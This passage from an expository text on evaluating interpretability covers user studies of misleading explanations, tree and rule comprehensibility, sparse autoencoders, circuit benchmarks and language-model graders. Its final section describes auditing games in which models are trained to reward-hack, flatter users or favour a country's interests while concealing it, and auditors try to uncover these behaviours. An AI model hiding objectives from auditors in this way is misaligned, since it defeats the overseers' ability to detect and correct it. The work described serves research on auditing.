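Lakkaraju and Bastani show how badly trust can fail as a measure of understanding. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and race and gender were clearly the facts they most wanted to exclude. The researchers then built a classifier that relied on race and gender and ignored the other two.

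They also built three sets of rules that imitated the classifier, each matching its answers at least 97% of the time. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw the classifier or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 9.1% |
| An imitation with race, gender and the two preferred features | 10% |
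| An imitation with none of these | 70% |
| An imitation with only the two preferred features | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each (9.1% is one person in eleven), so the percentages are rough estimates, but the gap is much too wide to be due to chance. The trick works because other facts about a defendant can reveal race, so a rule that never mentions race can reach nearly the same decisions as one that does.

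The students probably understood the rules they were shown, but they were wrong about the classifier behind the rules, which they had never seen. Forward prediction would not have exposed this mistake. The imitation that received 88% trust agreed with the classifier on 98.2% of test cases, so students who applied it correctly would have predicted almost all of the classifier's decisions. But they would have failed an *explain* question: if this defendant were of a different race and everything else stayed the same, would the answer change?

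Testers need to ask the same kind of question about the bank's prototype model, whose weight on debts never changes its answer. An officer who wrongly believes that debts can lead to a refusal will still predict many of the model's forecasts correctly. Asking the officer whether paying off the debts would change a refusal reveals the mistake immediately.

Some questions should have "can't tell from the explanation" as the right answer. Xuan, Small and colleagues ran an online study with 200 participants on whether people know what an explanation tells them and, more importantly, what it leaves out. A careful student who sees only the imitation without race should answer that it doesn't show whether the classifier uses race. As another remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students from the original group explore the classifier through several explanations, including some organised by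 race or gender. Only one of the six trusted the classifier, which is encouraging but not conclusive with so few people.

### What user tests cost

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid their 3,800 participants between $1 and $2.50 each, about $7,300 in total. That is cheap for a research project, but the participants were members of the public on a crowdsourcing site. The bank's test would take 160 trained officers away from their work, and settling the 4-point difference would take about 550. A hospital might be unable to recruit as many cardiologists, whatever it paid.

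A test with users gives a result for one group, one task and one way of displaying the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested one kind of model in one domain, and they say that results might differ for decision trees, rule lists, experts or medical decisions. They also can't rule out that details of their two models affected the results. For example, the eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which could easily look like a mistake.

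A training algorithm can't use such a test directly. It may compare thousands of trees in a few seconds, and testing each one would require a separate group of officers, preferably ones who hadn't just learned a similar tree. The bank could instead ask officers once how well they understand each feature, and have the algorithm favour the features with high ratings. This would probably keep out features like "score", the SVM's stored output, but people can understand every feature in a tree and still struggle to follow its branches.

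Piltaver and colleagues planned a more ambitious study. They would systematically vary the number of leaves, depth and branching of decision trees, measure how well people could use them, and use the results to derive a formula that predicts how comprehensible a new tree will be. An algorithm could compute this formula during training. The formula would be another heuristic test, but one checked against people's answers.

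## Do the size measures predict what people understand?

A node count can indicate how well people understand a model only if people do worse with models that have more nodes. Researchers have tested this by varying a model's size or structure and measuring how well people do with it. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, the number of leaves in a tree predicted almost perfectly how difficult people found the tree. In another, longer rule sets slowed people down but did not clearly make them less accurate. In a third, people sometimes preferred longer rules.

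### Trees with three to eleven leaves

Two years after describing their survey, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) published the results in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* The participants were data-mining researchers in Slovenia and informatics staff and students in Croatia. Of the 69 who started, 52 completed all 98 questions. The trees classified animals and had 3 to 11 leaves, a depth of 2 to 7, and 2 to 4 branches at each split. As far as possible, the experimenters changed one of these properties at a time.

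Question depth, which testers rarely count, mattered most. It is the depth of the deepest leaf someone must reach to answer a particular question about the tree. If the first split in a tree settles an applicant's case, predicting the tree's forecast for that applicant has a question depth of 1, however large the rest of the tree is. In forward prediction, greater question depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated difficulty in 16 of 18. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less consistently, and only when the question wasn't trivial.

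Question depth can distinguish trees that have the same number of leaves. A chain of seven questions has eight leaves, like the bank's large tree, but a depth of 7 instead of 3. If each question in the chain settles half of the applicants who reach it, the average applicant needs about two questions, compared with three in the large tree. A clerk would probably be faster with the chain, although its depth makes it look much worse. An auditor who has to follow the hardest cases would still need all seven questions.

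The structure of the trees had little effect on whether people answered correctly. They got 97.6% of forward predictions right, 96.0% of *validate* questions, 87.7% of *explain* questions and 72.8% of *discover* questions. Scores were slightly lower on deeper questions in every task except forward prediction, but the differences were not significant. Experience made a bigger difference. On *discover* questions, people with a doctorate in data mining scored 89%, compared with 64% for students.

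Participants also rated how hard each of eleven trees was to understand. The table shows how closely various measures followed the average ratings, with rough 95% intervals that account for the small number of trees.

| Measure of the tree | Correlation with average rating | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| Sum of the depths of all leaves | 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
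| Depth of the tree | 0.57 | −0.05 to 0.87 |
| Branches per question | 0.17 | −0.48 to 0.70 |

The number of leaves predicted understanding better than the number of nodes only because some of the trees had questions with three or four answers. If every question had been yes-or-no, the two counts would have had the same correlation with understanding.

The sum of the depths of all leaves equals Margot and Luta's interpretability index, since each leaf becomes a rule with one condition for every question above it. On these trees, the sum followed people's ratings less closely than the number of leaves did. Piltaver and colleagues proposed it as a new measure because it lets the user give each leaf a weight. If the weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, the sum becomes the average number of checks per case, which is about 2 for the chain and 3 for the large tree. This average seems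 the right measure for a clerk, but Piltaver and colleagues don't report how well it matched the ratings.

Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, people favoured a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by an average of 1.92. They favoured a coloured diagram over plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names over meaningless ones by 1.54. A node count would not reflect either difference in presentation. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees and suggest repeating the study in real domains such as bank loans.

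### Longer rule sets and new concepts

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, which are rule sets with no fixed order. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. Participants used rules to work out which meals would please an alien or which medicines would treat it. Because they had no prior knowledge of the aliens' tastes or illnesses, they had to rely on the rules.

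Each participant did three tasks: forward prediction, checking whether a suggested meal or medicine was consistent with the rules, and saying whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer to that check (the counterfactual task).

The experimenters wrote the rules by hand and varied them in three ways. They used 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's conclusion. They introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, each combining several facts about the alien. They also repeated the relevant facts 2 to 5 times across the rules. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

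| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out in full, not defined and named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from 1 new concept to 5 added about 24. After a correction for the many tests, both effects of new concepts were significant in both domains, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. The effects of lines and terms were significant only for medicines. (The article's text says they were significant only for meals, but the p-values in its table show the reverse.)

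A longer account of the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), helps explain why new concepts slowed people down so much more than extra lines did. The experimenters designed the questions to require every new concept, so each one added a step to the reasoning, much as greater question depth does in a tree. Extra lines only gave people more text to search. In both studies, the work needed for a particular answer slowed people down more than the size of the whole model did.

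Lage and colleagues expected people to be faster when each concept had a name and a definition, but people were faster when the rules spelled out the concept each time. The interpretability index would be better for the named version, even though it was slower. For example, a concept made of three conditions and used in two rules adds six conditions if the rules spell it out, but only five if one line defines it and each rule mentions it by name. However, the participants had only just learned these names. Naming a concept might well save time for a loan officer who has used the phrase "sound finances" for years and wouldn't need to look up the definition.

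None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, but people were significantly less accurate on counterfactual questions than on forward prediction in five of the six experiments. Harder rules probably didn't significantly reduce accuracy partly because people were told to put accuracy before speed, so they could take more time instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies, time limits made people much less accurate, because they would rather guess than leave a question unanswered. A clerk with a queue of applicants may therefore make more mistakes on harder rules, whereas these participants only took longer.

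The results also apply only to people who can already handle logical rules, because participants had to answer a full set of practice questions correctly to be included in the analysis. Over half of the recruits failed, which left 367 people.

### Why people may believe longer rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments of how plausible rules are. Their first experiment, which produced 1,002 of these judgments, tested whether the length of a rule makes a difference. Crowdsourcing workers saw 158 pairs of rules and said which rule in each pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The rules in a pair mostly covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally reliable. The paper reports the results as Kendall's τ, which is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule and negative if they tended to prefer the shorter one.

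| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the results for cities and mushrooms differ significantly from zero. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from ten pairs, with 25 judgments for each. The analysis treated every judgment as a separate data point, so a few oddly matched pairs could have had a large influence. In one pair, for example, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based only on an anise smell, while the long rule used its gills, stalk, ring and spores. If people preferred the long rule, the mention of anise may have influenced them more than the difference in length.

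The researchers suggest several cognitive biases that might make longer rules more convincing. The best known is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who was concerned about discrimination as a student. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "a bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles their idea of a typical case. In the same way, a rule with several fitting conditions may seem to describe a typical good borrower better than a rule with one.

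The comparison with Linda isn't exact, because adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule can make its conclusion more probable. For example, someone with a steady income and no large debts may well be more likely to repay than someone known only to have a steady income. The workers couldn't see that the two rules were about equally reliable, so trusting the more specific one was not a logical error.

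Some people may also have misunderstood "and", since "He invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. To check this, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with workers who had passed extra questions on the logical meaning of the word. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The extra questions also raised the failure rate on the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the second group may have differed from the first in more than its understanding of "and".

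Another bias is insensitivity to sample size. When workers saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, they preferred rules that were right more often (τ = 0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases but be right more often, so people with this bias would favour them in practice.

People also liked rules containing conditions that other workers had rated as relevant. A single highly relevant condition could be enough, and a longer rule has more chances to include one. The researchers proposed a similar explanation based on the recognition heuristic, the tendency to favour things one has heard of. They estimated each condition's familiarity from the prominence of its Wikipedia article and found no clear effect.

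### Speed, correctness and belief

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A longer mushroom rule takes more time to check and can still sound more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues separate plausibility from comprehensibility, and say that one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it. The studies of trees and decision sets showed that smaller models are faster to use and seem easier, but neither showed that they are significantly more comprehensible by that definition.

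Size does affect correctness in some conditions. Huysmans and colleagues found that beginners answered less accurately when models were larger. In the apartment experiments, people who saw eight weights were the worst at forward prediction. Larger models seem most likely to reduce accuracy when users are inexperienced or have to do arithmetic, but this is a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

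The correlation of 0.97 for trees and the τ of 0.37 for mushrooms are also on different scales. The first uses the average rating of each tree, so individual disagreements largely cancel out, while the second uses individual judgments. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that correlations between averages are generally larger. A leaf count can therefore predict a tree's average rating very well but be a poor guide to how one particular officer will rate it.

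In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 participants chose between solutions to combinatorial problems, which involve finding the best of many possible arrangements. They preferred solutions that were simpler on three measures of complexity, but all the measures together explained only about 8% of the variation in their choices. Allowing for differences between people raised this to 20%. A real preference for simplicity can therefore only weakly predict individual choices. The solutions were not classifiers, so the study doesn't show how well leaf counts work.

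*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) is closer to the bank's problem. Participants saw models for loan decisions and fraud in four forms: a formula that multiplies features together, and three simpler rules. They correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers, whichever form they saw, though they found the simpler rules easier. Preferences differed by profession. People in finance and risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and point-based rules in 29%, while AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and point-based rules in 72%. A count computed from the model alone could not have predicted these opposite preferences.

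### What the bank can infer from a count

The bank's small tree has four leaves and its large tree has eight, both within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested. The bank can reasonably expect its officers to find the large tree harder and take longer over it. It should still choose the size measure to suit the task, using the average question depth for forward prediction and the number of leaves for an auditor's questions about the whole policy.

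The bank can't infer from the counts how many more mistakes its officers will make with the larger tree. In its invented user test, the small tree had a 12-point lead in correct forward predictions, but the results for real trees of this size gave no reason to expect such a large gap. The bank also can't tell from the counts which tree the officers will find more believable.

Larger models are outside the tested range. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares simpler models that imitate a random forest, and recommends some of them for their compactness. For classification, the most compact method used two to five decisions, several others used five to nine, and the largest used 25 to 76. In one regression setting, the number reached 671. A model with 671 decisions is surely harder to follow than one with four, but we can't tell from the studies described here how much harder, or whether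 people stop reading a model altogether beyond some size. Among small models, choosing one with five decisions over one with seven may save the reader only a few seconds, which may not be worth any loss of accuracy.

### Checking a count against the bank's own officers

Since the published studies used animals, aliens and mushrooms, the bank may want to check whether node counts predict how well its own staff understand its own trees. It would select a sample of trees, have officers make forward predictions with them, and calculate the correlation r between each tree's node count and its share of correct answers. If nearly every answer is correct, the bank should use response times instead.

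Two trees are not enough, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. On the invented results, 7 nodes with 92% and 15 nodes with 80% give r = −1, which means nothing. To judge a correlation based on m trees, statisticians usually convert its size with Fisher's formula

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(m − 3). The intervals for the eleven animal trees come from this formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation, the bank needs about

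m = (2.8 / z)² + 3

trees. That is 10 trees if the true correlation has a size of 0.8, 29 if it is 0.5, and 85 if it is 0.3.

A test can detect a correlation without showing that the count is a good guide. If the bank tests 10 trees and finds a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95. With 30 trees, it narrows to between 0.62 and 0.90. I would want at least 20 trees before letting a training algorithm rely on the count.

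These figures apply only if the bank knows each tree's score exactly, but officers' answers vary by chance, which weakens the observed correlation. Suppose the true scores average 85% and typically differ from that by 6 points, and each officer answers ten questions about one tree. As before, answers from the same officer have a correlation of 0.1. If the true correlation with node count is 0.8, a bank with 40 officers per tree should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.74, and would need 12 trees and 480 officers to detect it. With 10 officers per tree, it should expect about 0.62, and would need 18 trees but only 180 officers. So it is better to test more trees with fewer officers each. Giving every officer several trees would reduce the number of officers further.

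The choice of trees matters as much as their number. If the sample ranges from 3 leaves to 300, the correlation will probably be high because the giant trees are so hard, even if the count can't predict whether a tree with eight leaves is harder than one with four. The sample should cover only the sizes the bank is choosing between. It should also include chains and balanced trees with the same number of leaves. Otherwise, leaves and depth will rise together, and the bank won't know which one slows its officers down. If the bank tries several counts and keeps the best, it should test that count on new trees, because the count's first result will be partly due to luck.

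A language model could replace the officers and answer questions about hundreds of trees in minutes, and some researchers already use language models in place of people to test forward prediction. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanation they are supposed to use. A simulator that guesses from general knowledge who will repay a loan could score well on every tree without reading any of them, and its scores would not show how node count affects understanding. A control run without any tree would reveal this, as it would with human participants.

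## Applying the three kinds of test to neural networks

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues. GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has 117 million parameters, and none of them is a rule or a question that a tester could count. A full list of them would describe the model exactly but wouldn't help anyone understand it. Researchers therefore explain a network with something else, such as a simpler model that imitates it or a list of concepts it seems to represent, and then test that explanation.

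Someone can fully understand an explanation of a network and still be wrong about the network, because the explanation may not describe it accurately. This problem did not arise with the bank's small tree, because an officer who reads the tree is reading the model itself.

### Clear explanations that are false

Faithfulness is how well an explanation captures how a model actually reaches its decisions. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from compactness, which they define by the mental effort an explanation demands, and note that the two often conflict. They find that the formulas researchers use for compactness measure an explanation's size rather than this effort.

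Suppose the bank trains a small neural network on its four features. The network approves everyone with a steady income, except people who also have large debts, less than five years in the job and a phone contract. The explanation "it approves anyone with a steady income" has one condition and is right about 15 of the 16 possible applicants. An ordered rule list that gets all 16 right needs four conditions. Officers would find the short explanation easier, but it is wrong about the people who are refused despite a steady income, and they are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

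Matching the network's answers isn't enough either. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that rules can closely imitate a classifier but leave out race and gender, which the classifier relied on.

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the network just by looking at it. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) give the example of a heat map that marks which parts of a picture led a network to classify it as a bird. If the map highlights an unexpected region, the viewer can't tell whether the network relied on the wrong part of the picture or the map is wrong. A map that looks sensible can also be wrong, because a faulty method can produce one for a faulty network. They conclude that researchers should evaluate comprehensibility with people and faithfulness separately, by technical means.

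The usual technical test of an explanation is to intervene in the network. If the explanation attributes a concept to some part, changing that part should change the answer in the way the explanation predicts. This test can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a network's answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. The edit combined a component that tracked the concept without affecting the output with one that could affect the output but was normally dormant. The test can also miss a part that the network does use, because removing it may change nothing if another part does the same job. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a successful edit as only moderate evidence that an explanation identifies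 the real mechanism.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent testing concerns one kind of explanation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small). These numbers are hard to interpret individually because the network uses the same numbers to represent many concepts.

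An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activation x as a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero. The basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it, has two steps:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and each column of V is the pattern of activity which that feature contributes. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a constant plus a sum of a few patterns. (These features are not inputs, as the bank's four features are. The SAE finds them during training.) Training minimises

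‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training does not specify which concepts the features should represent. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads texts that activate a feature and labels the feature.

One published SAE for GPT-2 has about 25,000 features, and an average of 65 are active on each token. A reader therefore sees 65 labelled features instead of 768 unlabelled numbers. The reconstruction accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, so even someone who perfectly understood every feature could not explain the other 7%.

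### Counting active features

The standard size count for an SAE is L₀, the average number of features active per token. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, explain that researchers use L₀, like other counts, because a training algorithm can't optimise people's ratings directly. But L₀ doesn't measure the size of the dictionary, the full set of features that a reader might have to learn.

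Suppose a body of text involves 20 independent concepts, each present in 10% of tokens. One SAE has a feature for each concept, so an average of 20 × 0.1 = 2 features are active per token. Another has a separate feature for every combination of concepts, so at most one is active on any token. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly.

| Invented dictionary | Features | L₀ | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
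| One feature per concept | 20 | 2 | 9.4 |
| One feature per combination | 1,048,575 | 0.88 | 10.3 |

The second dictionary is more than twice as good by L₀, although its reader would have to learn a million features instead of 20. Real SAEs show a milder form of this problem, called feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an SAE with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

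Their remedy is to count bits, using the two-part code that other researchers had applied to decision trees. A sender transmits the active features for each token, and also the decoder, which turns features back into activations. If B is the number of bits needed for a feature's strength and D is the number of features in the dictionary, each token takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits. With B = 7, the GPT-2 SAE takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. At the other extreme is a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one feature is then active, but naming it takes 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, because it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them.) The SAE in the middle has the shortest description, though the comparison flatters it a little, since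 the other two methods lose nothing.

The last column of the invented table comes from a more exact version of the same idea, which adds up the binary entropy of each feature. It correctly favours the dictionary of 20, but the larger dictionary needs only 10% more bits despite having more than 50,000 times as many features, because the number of bits needed to name a feature depends on the logarithm of the dictionary's size. The larger dictionary would also need a much longer decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of the count because the sender transmits it only once, so its length hardly matters when there are billions of tokens. It does matter to a person, who has to learn what the features mean before any of the tokens make sense.

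Description length is better for deciding whether a particular split is worthwhile. For example, two concepts might each be present in 10% of tokens, and a third feature could be added for tokens that have both.

| Invented case | L₀ without / with the third feature | Bits without / with the third feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both present in 1% of tokens | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.938 / 0.954 |
| Both present in 8% of tokens | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.938 / 0.685 |

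L₀ favours the extra feature in both cases, but description length favours it only when the two concepts usually occur together. The feature then resembles the loan officer's "sound finances".

In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The features looked like whole memorised digits when few were active and like small fragments when many were. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which could appear in several digits. Strokes do seem the most natural units for a person, but the researchers judged this by looking at the pictures, and description length alone could not have shown it.

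### The size of a circuit

An SAE describes what a network represents at one point. To explain how the network performs a task, researchers look for a circuit, a set of parts and connections that they think carries out the task. One standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), measures a circuit's size by its number of connections. Including a whole part of the network adds all of that part's outgoing connections, and including a fraction of its neurons adds the same fraction of those connections. For example, if a part has 1,000 neurons and 50 outgoing connections, including 100 of the neurons counts as 5 connections. As with rules and nodes, the choice of unit affects the ranking. Circuits made of whole parts did badly in the benchmark's tests,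 probably because each part adds so many connections.

Size is meaningless here without faithfulness, since the smallest circuit is the empty one. The tester runs the circuit by itself, replacing the activity of everything outside it with activity from a changed input, such as a sentence with different names. Faithfulness is then

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the answer that would fit the changed input. Suppose m is 5 for the whole network and 3 for the circuit. If the tester replaces everything, m falls to −3, because the network now answers the changed sentence. The circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

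Mueller and colleagues test circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and average how far faithfulness is from 1, so they don't have to choose one size. On the sentences about names, this average was about 0.7 for random circuits and 0.01 to 0.03 for the best methods, depending on the network. On a harder set of school science questions, it was 0.18 for the best method. Researchers can therefore locate the important connections for simple tasks quite well, but a circuit with 1% of a large network's connections may still be far too big for anyone to read.

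*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) comes closer to a readable size with a five-layer language model whose design forces its neurons to specialise. A median of 12 neurons is enough to reproduce one of the model's predictions. A person could inspect that many, but the model learned only from simple children's stories, and the next prediction may need a different 12.

### The same tests for every method

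Backhaus and Seiffert asked the same three questions about every type of classifier. Benchmarks for neural networks also apply the same tests to every explanation method, but they score what each trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) does, so two SAEs of the same type can get different scores. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and ran eight tests on them.

| Test | What it checks |
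|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the network still predicts text when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can detect a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature has gaps that other features fill |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French |
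| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of hazardous biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one concept leaves others intact |

Feature absorption shows how minimizing a size measure can make an explanation worse. An SAE with separate "animal" and "bird" features needs both to be active for a sparrow, because every bird is an animal. It can lower L₀, the number of active features, by learning "bird" and "animal other than a bird" instead. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may be active for 95% of such words and inactive for an arbitrary 5%. The label doesn't mention these exceptions, so a reader who trusted it would be wrong about those words.

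Most developers of SAEs had tried to improve reconstruction at a given L₀, but such gains did not reliably carry over to the other tests. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse than some rivals at reconstruction but the best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and both deletion tests. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 features to 65,000 generally raised the scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability. But it worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka, and made deleting a spurious correlation less effective in most designs.

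The old measure is still useful, since the basic SAE was the worst at reconstruction and also did worse than the newer designs on most of the other tests. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at low L₀ necessary but not sufficient. They don't add the eight scores together, because any weights would be arbitrary, and they warn that results can change with the network. For example, Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared in a smaller language model.

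Simpler methods did better than SAEs on several of the eight tasks, so an SAE that beats other SAEs may still do worse than a simpler method. The second set of tests in MIB checks whether a method can find where a network stores one step of a calculation. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. The tester takes the features that supposedly hold the carried digit, copies their values from the second sum into the first, and checks whether the network now answers 32 instead of 42.

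| Step and network | Method trained on this step | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, Gemma-2 | 76% | 63% | 54% |
| Position of the right option, Llama-3.1 | 74% | 69% | 55% |
| Carried digit, Gemma-2 | 31% | 33% | 32% |
| Carried digit, Llama-3.1 | 54% | 47% | 38% |

Each percentage shows how often the copied values had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. The first two rows are for easy multiple-choice science questions. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, which SAEs are supposed to improve on.

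Later benchmarks gave similar results. In CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers try to make a network answer in a chosen language. Adjusting the activations directly scored 84.5, and going through an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole difference. Korznikov and colleagues could check explanations against known units, because their model's neurons were specialised from the start. Transcoders, which imitate how a part of the network turns its input into its output, matched those neurons with 52.6% higher similarity than SAEs did.

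A reasonable defence of SAEs is that all these tests begin with a known concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend supervised methods for that situation and see SAEs as more useful for discovery, when nobody knows what to look for.

A method can also score well on a benchmark without helping people understand more. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on MIB, found that non-linear methods were substantially better at finding steps in a calculation. These methods may be harder for people to follow than the linear ones they replaced, but the score would not show this because the tests don't require anyone to read anything.

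### Language models as graders

The reader in the automated interpretability test is a language model. It first receives texts that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "text about birds". It then receives new texts, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate the feature. The share of correct predictions is the feature's score.

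This is forward prediction with a language model as the user, so the test is specific to that language model. Like a node count, the score is only a proxy for whether people would understand the feature.

The choice of texts can inflate the score. Suppose a feature responds only to birds, but the language model describes it as "text about animals". The test has ten texts about birds and ten random ones, one of which mentions a dog. The grader gets 19 of 20 right. If the tester replaces the random texts with ten about dogs, cats and horses, the same description gets 10 of 20, no better than guessing. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore call the evidence for a description strong only if the test includes such near misses.

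A more serious problem is that a feature can score well even if the network has learned nothing. The survey reports that Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on networks with random parameters and, in several settings, got overall scores similar to those for trained networks. An untrained network still receives different numbers for different words, so a feature can respond to one word and be easy to describe. The description may be correct, but it doesn't show what the network learned in training. Running the same test on a random network is an easy control, much like asking people to guess a tree's forecasts without seeing the tree.

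Automated scores may also reward splitting concepts into too many narrow features. "The letter P in chemical formulas" is easier to recognise than a broad, vague concept, which may be one reason why scores rose with dictionary size in SAEBench. Each feature is scored separately, so the scores don't reflect how many more features the reader has to deal with.

### Auditing a model for a hidden fault

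People can also use explanations to investigate a network, which tests discovery more directly. In an auditing game, the organisers train a language model to have a hidden fault, and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues held one in 2025, using a model they had trained to pursue high scores by illegitimate means (reward hacking) and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

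That is an impressive result on a realistic task, but with only four teams it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. To measure how much a single tool helps, the organisers would need many teams with the tool and many without it, since a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They built 56 models to audit, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to disclose it. The auditor questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. Allowing ten guesses makes the test fairly easy to pass, so a tool's value is how much it raises the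 auditor's success rate above the 35.5% achieved through ordinary conversation alone.

The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the network. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text. SAEs provided little benefit for any group of models, though they did help in one case, where the models were sceptical of AI regulation. For one version of that model, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. This weakens the argument that SAEs are useful for discovery, though only for this auditor and for faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

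Some audits failed because the auditor did not know what to do with an explanation, even though it was accurate and clear. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE found a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable auditors may make better use of such explanations. Human experts might too, but the automated runs cannot test this.

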